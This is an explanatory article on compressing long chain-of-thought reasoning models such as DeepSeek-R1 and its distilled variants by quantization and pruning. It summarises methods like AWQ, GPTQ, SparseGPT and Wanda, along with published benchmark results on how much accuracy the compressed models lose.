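# Pruning and quantizing long chain-of-thought reasoning models

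## How reasoning models work and how they are made smaller

Pruning and quantization shrink a neural network after training. Pruning removes some of the network's weights, the learned numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. Quantization keeps all the weights but stores each one in fewer bits. Engineers have used both for years on language models that reply in a sentence or a paragraph. Their use on reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before the final answer, is newer and its effects are less certain. The chain of thought for one problem is called a trace, and on hard mathematics it can run past 18,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.

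Long chains of thought take a long time to generate. The time needed for an answer is roughly the number of tokens times the time per token. Compression reduces the time per token, but it may also change the number of tokens. If a compressed model generates each token twice as fast but writes twice as many, it takes about as long to answer as the original.

### From prompt to answer

A language model writes one token at a time. It takes in everything written so far, computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, draws one, appends it and starts again. Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Accurately Pruned via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, describe the output for a prompt *x* as a trace *c* followed by an answer *y*, with probability

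$$\pi(c, y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(c_t \mid x, c_{<t}) \cdot \pi(y \mid x, c).$$

Each token in the trace depends on the prompt and every earlier token, including any mistakes, and the answer depends on the prompt and the whole trace.

The best-known open reasoning model is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and described in Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model encloses its reasoning trace in a pair of tags. It samples the closing tag, or end-of-thinking token, in the same way as every other token, and must produce it before an answer can begin. The only external limit on the reasoning is a cap on total output length, which DeepSeek set at 32,768 tokens in its own evaluation.

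R1 tends to use fewer than 100 tokens for a sum like 1 + 1. On a set of 366 problems from 2024 mathematics contests, it averaged 8,793 thinking tokens, with fewer than 7,000 on the simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. Some of these tokens go to self-verification, in which the model checks a step or an answer it has already reached. One sample trace in *DeepSeek-R1* concerns a problem that reduces to finding a positive integer *n* for which n⁴ + 289 is a perfect square. Midway through, the model writes "Wait, that seems too simplified. Let me check my steps" and goes back over the derivation. It then arrives at n = 12 and, before finishing, confirms that 12⁴ + 289 = 20,736 + 289 = 21,025 = 145².

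### DeepSeek-R1 and the models distilled from it

DeepSeek began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model of 671 billion parameters (another word for weights), of which 37 billion are active for any one token. A first experiment, R1-Zero, applied reinforcement learning and nothing else. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. Fixed rules then gave each attempt a reward *r* for a correct final answer and for keeping the trace inside its tags. Training made an attempt more or less likely according to how it compared with its group:

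$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}.$$

Although the reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning, accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Outputs grew longer, and words such as "wait", "verify" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. The habit of checking came partly from the base model, whose training text, DeepSeek acknowledges, already contained a good deal of worked reasoning.

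R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages: fine-tuning on a few thousand readable examples, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on about 800,000 curated samples, and more reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. About 600,000 of the curated samples are reasoning problems. DeepSeek made these by having an intermediate version of the model attempt each prompt several times and keeping only the correct, readable attempts. The mathematics samples average about 6,100 tokens and the code samples about 7,400. The other 200,000 samples cover writing, translation, factual questions and similar tasks.

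DeepSeek used the same 800,000 samples to fine-tune six smaller models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. Training a smaller model on a stronger model's output, in this case its reasoning traces, is called distillation. The fine-tuning took two or three passes through the data, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The distilled models were therefore trained only on another model's recoveries from error and never rewarded for recovering from their own. The distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model still solved 72.6% of AIME 2024, against 47.0% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. In earlier trials with even smaller models, reinforcement learning had led to repetition as the outputs grew longer.

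Most compression experiments use these six models because they need far less hardware than the full R1. DeepSeek's sample instructions for running the full model use 16 data-centre GPUs, while Lucas and colleagues did all their one-shot pruning of the distilled Qwen models on a single one.

Reasoning models also show strong test-time scaling, which means their accuracy improves when they think longer or sample more answers. On AIME 2024, taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raises R1's score from 79.8% to 86.7% and the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 55.5% to 83.3%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, gains only about four points, from 9.3% to 13.4%. The benefit of longer thinking is harder to demonstrate. R1 writes more on harder problems, but testing whether the extra tokens help requires varying the token budget on the same problems.

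### Storing the numbers in fewer bits

An uncompressed model, the baseline in all these experiments, keeps every weight and stores it at 16-bit precision. Seven billion weights then take up 14 gigabytes, and the processor has to fetch all of them from memory for each new token. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, measured this on a consumer graphics card and found that memory traffic, more than arithmetic, limits the speed of generation. For one user and a trace of 8,000 tokens, the traffic comes to 112 terabytes. At 4 bits per weight it would be 28. (A server that handles many users at once can share each fetch among them.)

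The basic operation is rounding to a grid. For a block of numbers *X* and a width of *b* bits, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, give it as

$$Q(X) = s \cdot \text{round-to-grid}(X/s), \qquad s = \frac{\max(X) - \min(X)}{2^b - 1}.$$

Here *s* is the step between neighbouring grid points, which are numbered from 0 to 2ᵇ − 1. Weights can be negative, so a simple implementation subtracts the smallest value first and adds it back at the end. For example, the four invented weights −0.42, −0.05, 0.11 and 0.63 span a range of 1.05. Four bits divide that range into 15 steps of 0.07, and three bits divide it into 7 steps of 0.15.

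| Weight | Stored at 4 bits | Error | Stored at 3 bits | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.42 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 | 0 |
| −0.05 | −0.07 | 0.02 | −0.12 | 0.07 |
| 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 0.63 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.63 | 0 |

Removing one bit slightly more than doubles both the step and the maximum rounding error. Outliers can increase both even more. If the last weight were 6.3 instead of 0.63, the 4-bit step would grow to 0.448, and −0.05 and 0.11 would both be rounded to 0.028. Practical schemes therefore compute a separate step for each small group of weights, often 128 of them.

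Post-training quantization lowers the precision of a finished model's weights without retraining it. The simplest version rounds each weight to the nearest point on a grid of allowed values. The two refinements used most in experiments on reasoning models are GPTQ and AWQ. GPTQ (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) rounds a layer's weights column by column, adjusting the remaining columns after each step to cancel as much of the new error as possible. AWQ (Lin and colleagues) uses the observation that about 1% of the weight channels, those that multiply large inputs, matter far more than the rest. It scales these weights up before rounding and scales their inputs down by the same factor. The rounding error stays about the same size but is multiplied by a smaller input, so it affects the output less. If the factor is too large, the scaled weights widen the grid spacing for neighbouring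 weights, which are then rounded less accurately.

Besides its weights, a running model holds activations and a key-value cache in memory. Activations are the intermediate values that pass from layer to layer. Quantizing them as well as the weights lets the hardware multiply in low-precision arithmetic, which takes less compute. Activations are harder to round because a few of them are very large and stretch the grid, as 6.3 did above. The key-value cache stores intermediate results for every token already in the context, so they don't have to be recomputed. It grows with each new token, so shrinking it saves more memory in a reasoning model, which produces long traces, than in one that gives short replies. In the shorthand for these choices, W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W8A8KV8 means 8 bits for weights, activations and cache.

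### Removing weights

Pruning sets weights to zero or takes them out, and sparsity is the share that has gone. The difficulty lies in choosing them. The ideal test, to delete a set of weights and see whether the model still reasons, is out of the question for billions of weights, so most methods settle for a local substitute: they try to keep the output of each layer close to what it was. In the notation of Lucas and colleagues, a layer with weight matrix *W* and inputs *X* gets a sparser matrix *Ŵ* that solves

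$$\min_{\hat W} \; \lVert WX - \hat W X \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \hat W \rVert_0 \le S,$$

where the second expression counts the non-zero weights and *S* is the number allowed. GPTQ minimises the same squared error, with a limit on bits in place of the limit on non-zero weights.

The inputs *X* come from calibration data, which is sample text that engineers run through the model to record what each layer receives. The objective above preserves a layer's behaviour only on those inputs. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) used 128 passages of 2,048 tokens from C4, a collection of ordinary web text, and that became a common default. It suits a model that reads a long prompt and writes a short reply, but a reasoning model often writes far more than it reads, so researchers have also tried calibrating on the model's own traces.

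The simplest pruning rule deletes the smallest weights, and it can go badly wrong. Suppose a neuron computes 0.1 × 50 + 1 × 0.5. Deleting the smaller weight changes the output by 5, and deleting the larger one changes it by 0.5. Gaps of this kind are real: in large language models a few features run about 100 times larger than typical ones, as Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, note from earlier work. Their method, Wanda, scores each weight by its size times the overall magnitude of its input,

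$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2,$$

and removes the lowest scorers among the weights that feed each output. The remaining weights stay as they were.

SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the ones it removes. If one input is always half of another, a neuron can drop the weight on the first and add half of it to the weight on the second without changing its output. Real inputs are only partly redundant, but the same idea applies. SparseGPT works through a layer column by column, deleting weights and updating those to the right to compensate for the error. Frantar and Alistarh built it in the same framework as GPTQ, and it can prune and quantize in a single pass. A model at 50% sparsity with 4-bit weights needs 3 bits per original weight, an average of 2 for the surviving values and 1 to mark whether each weight survived.

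Pruning results on ordinary language models looked very good. SparseGPT removed half the weights of a 175-billion-parameter model without raising its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Wanda, also at 50% sparsity, kept a 65-billion-parameter Llama within half a point of its original average on seven short tasks, though the 7-billion-parameter version lost almost six points. These tests measure how well a model predicts the next word or answers a short question, so they would not reveal damage that appears only after several thousand tokens.

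What a pruning method removes matters as much as how it chooses. *Think Before You Prune* (Wang, Diao and colleagues, 2025) draws the main distinction, between unstructured and structured pruning. Unstructured pruning deletes individual weights anywhere in a matrix. It reduces accuracy the least, but ordinary hardware gains little speed from scattered zeros. A compromise is the 2:4 pattern, which sets two of every four consecutive weights to zero and which some NVIDIA chips can use to run faster. Structured pruning removes whole units, such as attention heads or channels, and leaves a smaller dense network that runs faster on any GPU. Layer pruning removes the largest units, entire transformer layers, which are the stacked blocks that make up the model. Instead of using the layer-by-layer objective, structured pruning methods often use gradients to estimate how much removing a unit would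 change the model's final loss.

### The tests and their noise

Five tests recur in the experiments. GSM8K consists of school word problems in basic arithmetic and algebra. MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, some easy and some hard. AIME supplies 30 contest problems a year, each with a single number as its answer. GPQA-Diamond asks multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at doctoral level, so it calls on stored knowledge as well as reasoning. LiveCodeBench collects recent programming-contest problems and runs the model's code against test cases. These are the scores that DeepSeek published for the uncompressed models, in percent solved on a single try, averaged over repeated tries:

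| Model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
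| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

Small differences on these tests mean little. On a 30-problem AIME, one problem is worth 3.3 points, and a model with a true success rate of 50% has a standard error of about 9 points on a single run. Outputs vary from run to run because evaluators sample with some randomness; DeepSeek found that always choosing the most likely token makes long outputs more repetitive. DeepSeek averaged 64 tries per AIME problem, which removes most of the sampling noise but not the variation due to which 30 problems were set. Liu and colleagues pooled four years of AIME into 120 problems, which halves the standard error. MATH-500 is steadier, with a standard error of 1.3 points at 90% accuracy, but Lucas and colleagues still report that a lightly pruned model scored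 a point above the original, most likely by chance. Comparisons between a model and its compressed version are somewhat more reliable than these standard errors suggest, because both are tested on the same problems, but a gap of one or two points from a single run is still weak evidence of a real difference.

### Why long traces might be fragile, and why they might not

Liu and colleagues describe an intuitive concern that rounding errors could accumulate over a long trace, because rounding disturbs each token a little and later tokens build on the disturbed ones. A toy calculation shows how strong the effect could be. If each step of a solution has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, compression doubles this to 0.2%, and one wrong step ruins the answer, then success over 20 steps falls from 98% to 96%, a difference too small for a noisy test to detect. Over 1,000 steps, success falls from 37%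 to 14%.

The last assumption is weak. A reasoning model can notice a wrong step and go back, and R1's training rewarded whatever led to a right final answer. If the model catches and repairs nine errors in ten, the same doubling of the error rate over 1,000 steps lowers success only from 90% to 82%. The repair rate then matters as much as the error rate. If compression also weakens self-verification, so that the model catches only eight errors in ten, success drops to 67%. Repairs also use tokens. A compressed model that makes more mistakes and fixes them may stay as accurate but produce longer outputs, until it runs out of its token budget before giving an answer.

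## Quantizing the distilled R1 models: how few bits are enough

Liu and colleagues posted the broadest early experiment on how few bits a reasoning model needs in April 2025 and revised it that August. They quantized all six distilled R1 models and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba's Qwen team trained by reinforcement learning. They ran every version on the five benchmarks described above, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per response. The AIME scores are all multiples of 1/120, so each model apparently attempted each of the 120 problems once.

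Liu and colleagues quantized the weights alone, the key-value cache alone, or the weights, activations and cache together. For the weights alone, they used AWQ and GPTQ. Most methods for quantizing all three first transform the numbers to reduce activation outliers. SmoothQuant rescales channels to make the activations easier to quantize and the weights somewhat harder. QuaRot multiplies by a fixed rotation matrix, which spreads each outlier over many channels, and builds the reverse rotation into the weights. FlatQuant learns a separate transformation for each layer from calibration data.

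### Where accuracy starts to fall

The table gives the change in average score over the five benchmarks, in points. The weight columns use AWQ, and the W8A8KV8 and W4A4KV4 columns use FlatQuant. The cache columns use QuaRot, except for the two smallest Qwen models, where QuaRot fails and a simplified version of KVQuant replaces it.

| Model | Uncompressed score | W8A8KV8 | 4-bit weights | 4-bit cache | 3-bit weights | 3-bit cache | W4A4KV4 |
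|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48.72 | −0.41 | −1.36 | −1.30 | −16.58 | −11.04 | −10.33 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.30 | +0.88 | −1.13 | −1.71 | −6.76 | −5.01 | −10.36 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 59.70 | −0.08 | −3.41 | +0.41 | −13.39 | −4.03 | −5.81 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 71.88 | −1.28 | −1.94 | −0.96 | −5.31 | −1.89 | −4.46 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 74.49 | +0.05 | −0.82 | −0.08 | −3.23 | −2.19 | −2.33 |
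| QwQ-32B | 78.02 | +0.18 | −1.57 | −0.14 | −5.23 | −4.43 | −0.84 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 74.08 | +0.36 | −2.59 | −0.64 | −7.23 | −2.91 | −3.42 |

Quantizing everything to 8 bits causes losses too small to distinguish from noise. Liu and colleagues report that the best 8-bit method for each model stays within 1 point of the uncompressed score. This slightly overstates how well 8-bit quantization works, because the best method was picked using the same test questions. FlatQuant lowers the 14B model's score by 1.28 points, but SmoothQuant raises it by 1.03. Rounding has no obvious way of making a model better at mathematics, so that gain is a fair indication of how much these averages vary by chance.

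With 4-bit weights, the 1.5B model loses 1.36 points and the 32B model loses 0.82. Larger models don't always lose less, since the 70B Llama model loses more than the 7B Qwen model. At 3 bits, the 1.5B model loses 16.58 points, a third of its score, and the number of AIME problems it solves falls from 26 to 4 out of 120. The 32B model loses 3.23 points.

At 3 bits, the choice of rounding method matters as much as the bit width. The 1.5B model loses 10.65 points with GPTQ and 16.58 with AWQ, but the 8B Llama model loses 26.97 with GPTQ and 13.39 with AWQ. Liu and colleagues recommend AWQ because it does about as well overall, takes less work to apply and depends less on the calibration data. Calibrating 3-bit GPTQ on the 1.5B model's own traces for mathematics problems, instead of on Wikipedia text, raised the model's average from 28.25 to 38.07. The same switch raised its average with AWQ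 by 1.80 points.

They argue that AWQ only needs to identify the channels with large inputs, which are the same in both kinds of text, whereas GPTQ's error corrections may not suit a chain of thought if they were fitted to encyclopedia articles. *Attend to Your Own Thoughts* (2026) reports a similar pattern in another model, Qwen3-4B, where calibrating on reasoning traces helped most at 2 bits and below.

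The 3-bit threshold therefore depends on the quantization method. In *Right On Q* (2026), 3-bit GPTQ reduces the average score of Qwen3-1.7B on nine benchmarks from 67.58 to 16.14, while AutoRound, which tunes the rounding decisions by gradient descent, leaves it at 51.97. Retraining the quantized model on its own traces raises the average to 60.77. At 2 bits, AutoRound's average is only 11.78. Retraining also helps at 2 bits. *Towards Quantization-Aware Training for Ultra-Low-Bit Reasoning LLMs* reports that a retrained 2-bit Qwen3-8B beat post-training methods by 50.45% on average over five reasoning benchmarks. However, retraining takes far more compute than calibration, and the results in the rest of this section come from models that were not retrained after quantization.

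### Repeated sampling and different hardware

A single attempt per problem is a weak basis for calling a 1-point loss real or a 4-bit model lossless. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), the uncompressed 1.5B model's score on AIME 2024 ranged from 18.3 to 36.7 across 16 random seeds. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues studied ordinary Llama models in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (2024) and later extended the study to the six R1 distillations. To reduce the noise from variation between runs, they drew 20 responses to every question. They tested three formats on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond: 8-bit integers for weights and activations, 8-bit floating-point numbers for both, and 4-bit integer weights.

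Averaged over the six models and three formats, the quantized versions kept 99.0% of the uncompressed score. The two 8-bit formats raise that average. With 4-bit weights it was 97.6%, ranging from 99.5% for the 32B model to 93.5% for the 1.5B model. Kurtić and colleagues used GPTQ with carefully chosen clipping, which limits the range of the quantization grid so that a few extreme weights don't stretch it. On ordinary Llama models, they found that this worked better than AWQ for open-ended tasks, especially coding.

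Their result for the smallest model is more worrying than the one in the table above. With 4-bit weights, the model's AIME 2024 score fell from 30.1 to 24.6. If the spreads they print are standard deviations between runs, that drop is more than three times its standard error. Liu and colleagues found that the 4-bit AWQ version of the same model gained 1.66 points on AIME, or two problems out of 120. The two experiments used different rounding methods and partly different problems, but the first deserves more trust because it took 20 samples per question. Four-bit weights probably do some damage to a 1.5B reasoning model, and a single run over 120 problems can easily fail to show it.

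Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Case Study of Selected PTQ Baselines for Reasoning LLMs*, repeated much of the experiment on Huawei's Ascend processors, with the same benchmarks, sampling settings and token limit. They tested the 1.5B, 7B and 14B Qwen distillations and QwQ-32B. Their results for weight quantization agree fairly well with the earlier ones. Four-bit AWQ lowered the 7B model's score by 0.55 points and the 14B model's by 1.16, but it lowered the 1.5B model's by 4.44. With three-bit AWQ, the 7B model lost 5.83 points, the 14B model 4.42 and the 1.5B model 22.70. With everything quantized to 8 bits, FlatQuant kept the 7B and 14B models within half a point of their uncompressed scores, while the 1.5B model lost 5.15 points. Their uncompressed 1.5B model had scored two points higher than the one in the earlier experiment, which may account for part of that loss.

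With W4A4KV4, the 14B model lost 38.98 points on Ascend, against 4.46 in the original experiment with the same method. The 7B model often looped endlessly without producing the token that ends a response. Luo and colleagues then ran the same calibration on a different device, where it went smoothly for the 7B model. On Ascend, the error oscillated during calibration, and one or a few layers ended up with errors large enough to ruin the whole model's output. Both runs only simulated 4-bit arithmetic, rounding the numbers but computing in higher precision, so the cause was probably small numerical differences between the devices that the calibration amplified. A published accuracy figure for W4A4KV4 may therefore not carry over to other hardware.

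### Outliers in the key cache

With QuaRot and a 4-bit cache, the 7B Qwen model's average fell from 63.30 to 6.25, one of the worst results in the original experiment. This drop has little to do with reasoning. The model solved fewer than 1% of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K, while the 14B model's average fell by less than a point with the same settings.

Liu and colleagues traced the failure to a design choice in the Qwen models. For each token, a transformer computes a key, a list of numbers used to calculate how much attention later tokens give it. Qwen models add a constant, called a bias, to each channel of the key, and in the small models some of these biases are very large, with absolute values of up to 402 in the 1.5B model. Distillation from R1 left the large biases in place.

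QuaRot splits the channels of each token's key into groups of 128, and the channels in a group share one quantization grid. If a group's values range from 0 to 402, four bits divide that range into steps of 26.8, so every value below 13.4 becomes zero and the information that distinguishes one token from another is lost. QuaRot's rotation spreads the outlier across channels, but evidently not enough to prevent this. KVQuant gives each channel its own grid across many tokens, so a channel whose values all lie near 402 needs only a narrow range and doesn't affect the other channels.

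Even with separate grids, the 7B model averaged only 7.52 when its cache was 4-bit. The fix was to round each key before adding the bias, which the cache doesn't need to store because it is the same for every token. This brought the 7B model back up to 61.59 and raised the 1.5B model from 34.78 to 47.41.

The same outliers cause a subtler problem for FlatQuant, and this one does depend on the length of the trace. The model encodes each token's position by rotating pairs of channels in its key through an angle that depends on the position. An outlier in one channel therefore leaks into its neighbour by an amount that changes along the trace. A transformation that FlatQuant learns from short passages will not fit the pattern of outliers further on. When Liu and colleagues lengthened the calibration passages for the 1.5B model, its loss at W4A4KV4 shrank steadily:

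| Length of calibration passages | Average score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| about 2,000 tokens | 32.46 | 16.26 |
| about 4,000 tokens | 38.39 | 10.33 |
| about 8,000 tokens | 43.02 | 5.70 |

They used the middle setting for their main results to save computing time, so the 10-point loss in the main table overstates the unavoidable loss from 4-bit arithmetic in this model. The outliers may also partly explain why the 7B Qwen model tolerates 3-bit weights better than the 8B Llama model does, while the Llama model tolerates low-precision caches and activations better.

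### Harder problems lose more

Liu and colleagues found that quantization lowers scores more on harder tests. At W4A4KV4 the 32B model lost 4.17 points on AIME, 1.40 on MATH-500 and nothing on GSM8K. The AIME loss is five problems out of 120, which would be unremarkable on its own, but the same ordering appears in most of the other severe settings. With 3-bit AWQ the 7B model lost 15.00, 4.80 and 2.42 points on the three tests, and the 70B Llama model lost 16.67, 4.00 and 0.61. On MATH-500, which sorts its problems into five levels of difficulty, the 14B model at W4A4KV4 did about as well overall as the uncompressed one but lost more than 2 points on the hardest level.

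Comparing losses in points can mislead when the original scores differ widely. With 3-bit AWQ, the 1.5B model lost 18.34 points on AIME, 35.60 on MATH-500 and 18.80 on GSM8K, but its original AIME score was only 21.67. As shares of the original scores, the losses are 85%, 42% and 22%, which follow the usual order, with AIME highest and GSM8K lowest.

Hard problems may suffer more because their traces are longer, which gives rounding errors more room to accumulate, or because they require steps that the model only just manages, which a small disturbance is more likely to disrupt. The data can't separate these explanations, because the harder problems also have the longer traces. A model that solves school word problems easily can absorb some damage without its score changing. Results with a 4-bit cache are direct evidence against the simplest version of the accumulation explanation. With such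 a cache, every key and value that the model looks back at carries a rounding error, and AIME traces run to more than 10,000 tokens. Yet the 14B model scored exactly the same on AIME with a 4-bit QuaRot cache as without one, and the 32B model lost 1.67 points, or two problems.

### Distillation or reinforcement learning

QwQ-32B and the distilled 32B Qwen model are the same size, but QwQ was trained to reason with reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues report that QwQ is more sensitive to quantization. On AIME, 3-bit weights lowered QwQ's score by about 15 points and the distilled model's by about 10, while a 3-bit cache lowered them by about 17 and 8. The researchers speculate that a distilled model learns general reasoning abilities from a stronger model, which gives it stable internal representations, whereas reinforcement learning produces specialized behaviour that small disturbances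 upset more easily. They did not test this explanation.

The comparison covers only one model of each kind, so it can't support a general rule. The two models also differ in training data and initial ability. Uncompressed QwQ solved 88 of the AIME problems and the distilled model 74, so QwQ had more hard problems it could start getting wrong. Which model loses more also depends on the quantization method. The 15-point and 10-point losses come from AWQ, but QwQ lost less than the distilled model on the five-test average with 3-bit GPTQ (2.18 points against 4.77) and with FlatQuant at W4A4KV4 (0.84 against 2.33).

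In Luo and colleagues' tests on Ascend, 3-bit GPTQ lowered QwQ's average score by 6.95 points, about three times the drop in the original experiment. (This drop is measured from 77.76, the mean of uncompressed QwQ's five scores, because the printed average of 81.29 does not match them.) Since results for nominally the same setting can vary that much between laboratories, a gap of two or three points between two models is weak evidence about the effect of their training. A convincing test would take several starting models, train each one both ways to similar accuracy, and quantize all of them by the same methods.

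### Trace length, checking and extra thinking time

Liu and colleagues found that mild quantization (4-bit weights, a 4-bit cache or W8A8KV8) caused little token inflation, or lengthening of the traces relative to those of the uncompressed models. With 3-bit weights or W4A4KV4 the traces grew longer, most of all in the 1.5B model, which also lost the most accuracy. Every model wrote longer traces on harder problems, but mild quantization caused no more token inflation there than on easier ones. These results are averages over whole benchmarks or difficulty levels. Later studies, covered in a later section, measured trace length in more detail.

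The form of the traces also changed little. Liu and colleagues divided sample traces into understanding the problem, working on it, checking and answering, and found the same sequence in quantized models, even where the answer was wrong. In one example, the checking stage missed a copying error. The problem gives three points in space and asks for the angle ABC, which is 120 degrees. The 32B model in MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format that lowered its average score by 12 points, copied one coordinate of C as −1 instead of −2. The rest of its working followed correctly from the wrong number and gave 126 degrees. The model then double-checked its calculations using the same wrong coordinate, wrote that each step was correct and answered 126 degrees.

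So a quantized model can still check its work but fail to catch its errors. A handful of examples can't show how often this happens, or whether quantized models miss more of their own errors than uncompressed ones do. Counting how often a model checks its work wouldn't show this either, since this trace would score well.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether quantized models still benefit from thinking longer. They controlled the length of the traces by cutting some short and extending others, appending the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop. On MATH-500, models with 4-bit and 3-bit weights both improved as their traces grew, up to a point, and then got worse. The gains were generally smaller than for the uncompressed models. Quantization therefore weakens test-time scaling without eliminating it, at least when the extra thinking is forced. Liu and colleagues suspect that rounding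 errors build up along the trace. But the gains would also be smaller if the quantized models often failed to spot their own mistakes, since another round of checking would then help less, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

### A large model at 3 bits or a small one at 16

When memory is fixed, the useful comparison is between different models that take up the same number of gigabytes. At 3 bits, the distilled 32B model and QwQ each take up about 14.5 GB, roughly as much as the 7B model at 16 bits. With AWQ they scored 51.87 and 52.99 on LiveCodeBench, about 17 points above the 7B model's 35.45. The size of the lead depended on the quantization method. With GPTQ, the distilled 32B model scored 41.04, less than 6 points ahead of the 7B model. The 14B model with 4-bit weights also outperformed the 16-bit 7B model while using less memory, averaging 69.94 over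 the five tests against 63.30.

The larger model is still slower, because it does more work per token. Liu and colleagues estimated running times on LiveCodeBench from token counts and the Qwen team's published per-token speeds. By that estimate, 4-bit models gave more accuracy for the time spent than 8-bit or 16-bit ones. Kurtić and colleagues measured speed directly on ordinary Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, and found that 4-bit weights made a single request 1.5 to 2.5 times faster. For servers handling many requests at once, 8-bit weights and activations generally gave the highest throughput. These gains depend on software written for the chip. When Luo and colleagues ran the 7B distillation in real 8-bit arithmetic on Ascend, the AIME problems took 1 hour 47 minutes, compared with 1 hour 10 minutes for the uncompressed model, probably because the processor spent so much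 time converting numbers to 8 bits during the run.

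## Compressing R1 to find which weights its reasoning depends on

Storing every weight at the same low precision is wasteful if a model's reasoning depends heavily on only a few of them. Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025) tried to identify those weights in *When Reasoning Meets Compression*. They compressed the full DeepSeek-R1 and four of its distillations and measured the effect on accuracy. They then scored every weight matrix in two of the smaller models by its effect on reasoning behaviors such as switching approaches. Finally, they damaged or protected a few matrices to test whether the scores predicted the change in accuracy.

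Zhang and colleagues average accuracy over three tests: AIME 2024, FOLIO and Temporal Sequences. FOLIO has 203 logic questions in which the model must judge whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain given some premises. Temporal Sequences has 250 multiple-choice questions about when during a day a person could have been free to do something. A later section covers a fourth test, MuSiQue, which requires facts from memory. They ran most models three times, but the full R1 and its low-bit versions only once.

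### The full R1 below three bits

The low-bit versions come from Unsloth, a company that makes software for fine-tuning and running open models. Its method, dynamic quantization, keeps sensitive parts of a model at higher precision and rounds the rest coarsely.

R1 suits this method because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain many blocks of weights, called experts, and a small matrix called a router picks a few of them for each token. In the 2.51-bit version, Unsloth stores about 88% of the weights, mostly those of the experts, at about 2.5 bits. The embedding matrix, which converts tokens into vectors, gets 4 bits, and the output head, which converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token, gets 6 bits. The routers and normalization weights stay at 32 bits. They make up a tiny share of the model, so this adds little to its size, and a rounding error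 in a router could send a token to the wrong expert. The whole model takes up about 210 gigabytes at 2.51 bits per weight and about 133 gigabytes at 1.58 bits.

| Version of R1 | AIME 2024 | FOLIO | Temporal Sequences | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 73.3 | 76.4 | 99.6 | 83.1 |
| 2.51-bit | 76.7 | 77.8 | 100.0 | 84.8 |
| 1.73-bit | 66.7 | 78.3 | 99.6 | 81.5 |
| 1.58-bit | 66.7 | 75.4 | 94.0 | 78.7 |

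The 2.51-bit model answered five more of the 483 questions correctly than the full model, including one more AIME problem, which is not evidence that rounding helps. On AIME, both models scored below the 79.8 that DeepSeek reported for R1, each in a single run. Zhang and colleagues also ran the two models on different software, using DeepSeek's paid service for the full R1. Still, the results suggest that R1 loses little accuracy at 2.51 bits, where the distilled models would probably do badly.

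Quantizing R1 to 1.58 bits did the clearest damage on the easiest test, Temporal Sequences. The quantized model got 14 more questions wrong than the full R1, a drop of more than three standard errors. On AIME it solved two fewer problems, which could easily be chance.

The distilled 70B Llama model looks like the better choice for these tests at similar memory. Uncompressed, it takes up about 140 gigabytes and averages 81.8, while R1 compressed to 133 gigabytes averages 78.7. With 4-bit GPTQ, the 70B model needs only about 35 gigabytes and still averages 81.2.

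Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Capability Boundary of DeepSeek Models*, tested a 4-bit version of the full R1 on 678 questions based on practical tasks and had another language model grade the answers. R1's overall score fell by only 0.84%, but its logical reasoning score dropped from above 85 to between 80 and 85. On average, all the reasoning models they quantized lost 6.49% on logical reasoning and 0.32% on text generation and planning.

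### Where the distilled models break down

| Model | Version | AIME 2024 | FOLIO | Temporal Sequences | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Uncompressed | 65.6 | 79.8 | 99.9 | 81.8 |
| | 4-bit GPTQ | 66.7 | 77.0 | 99.9 | 81.2 |
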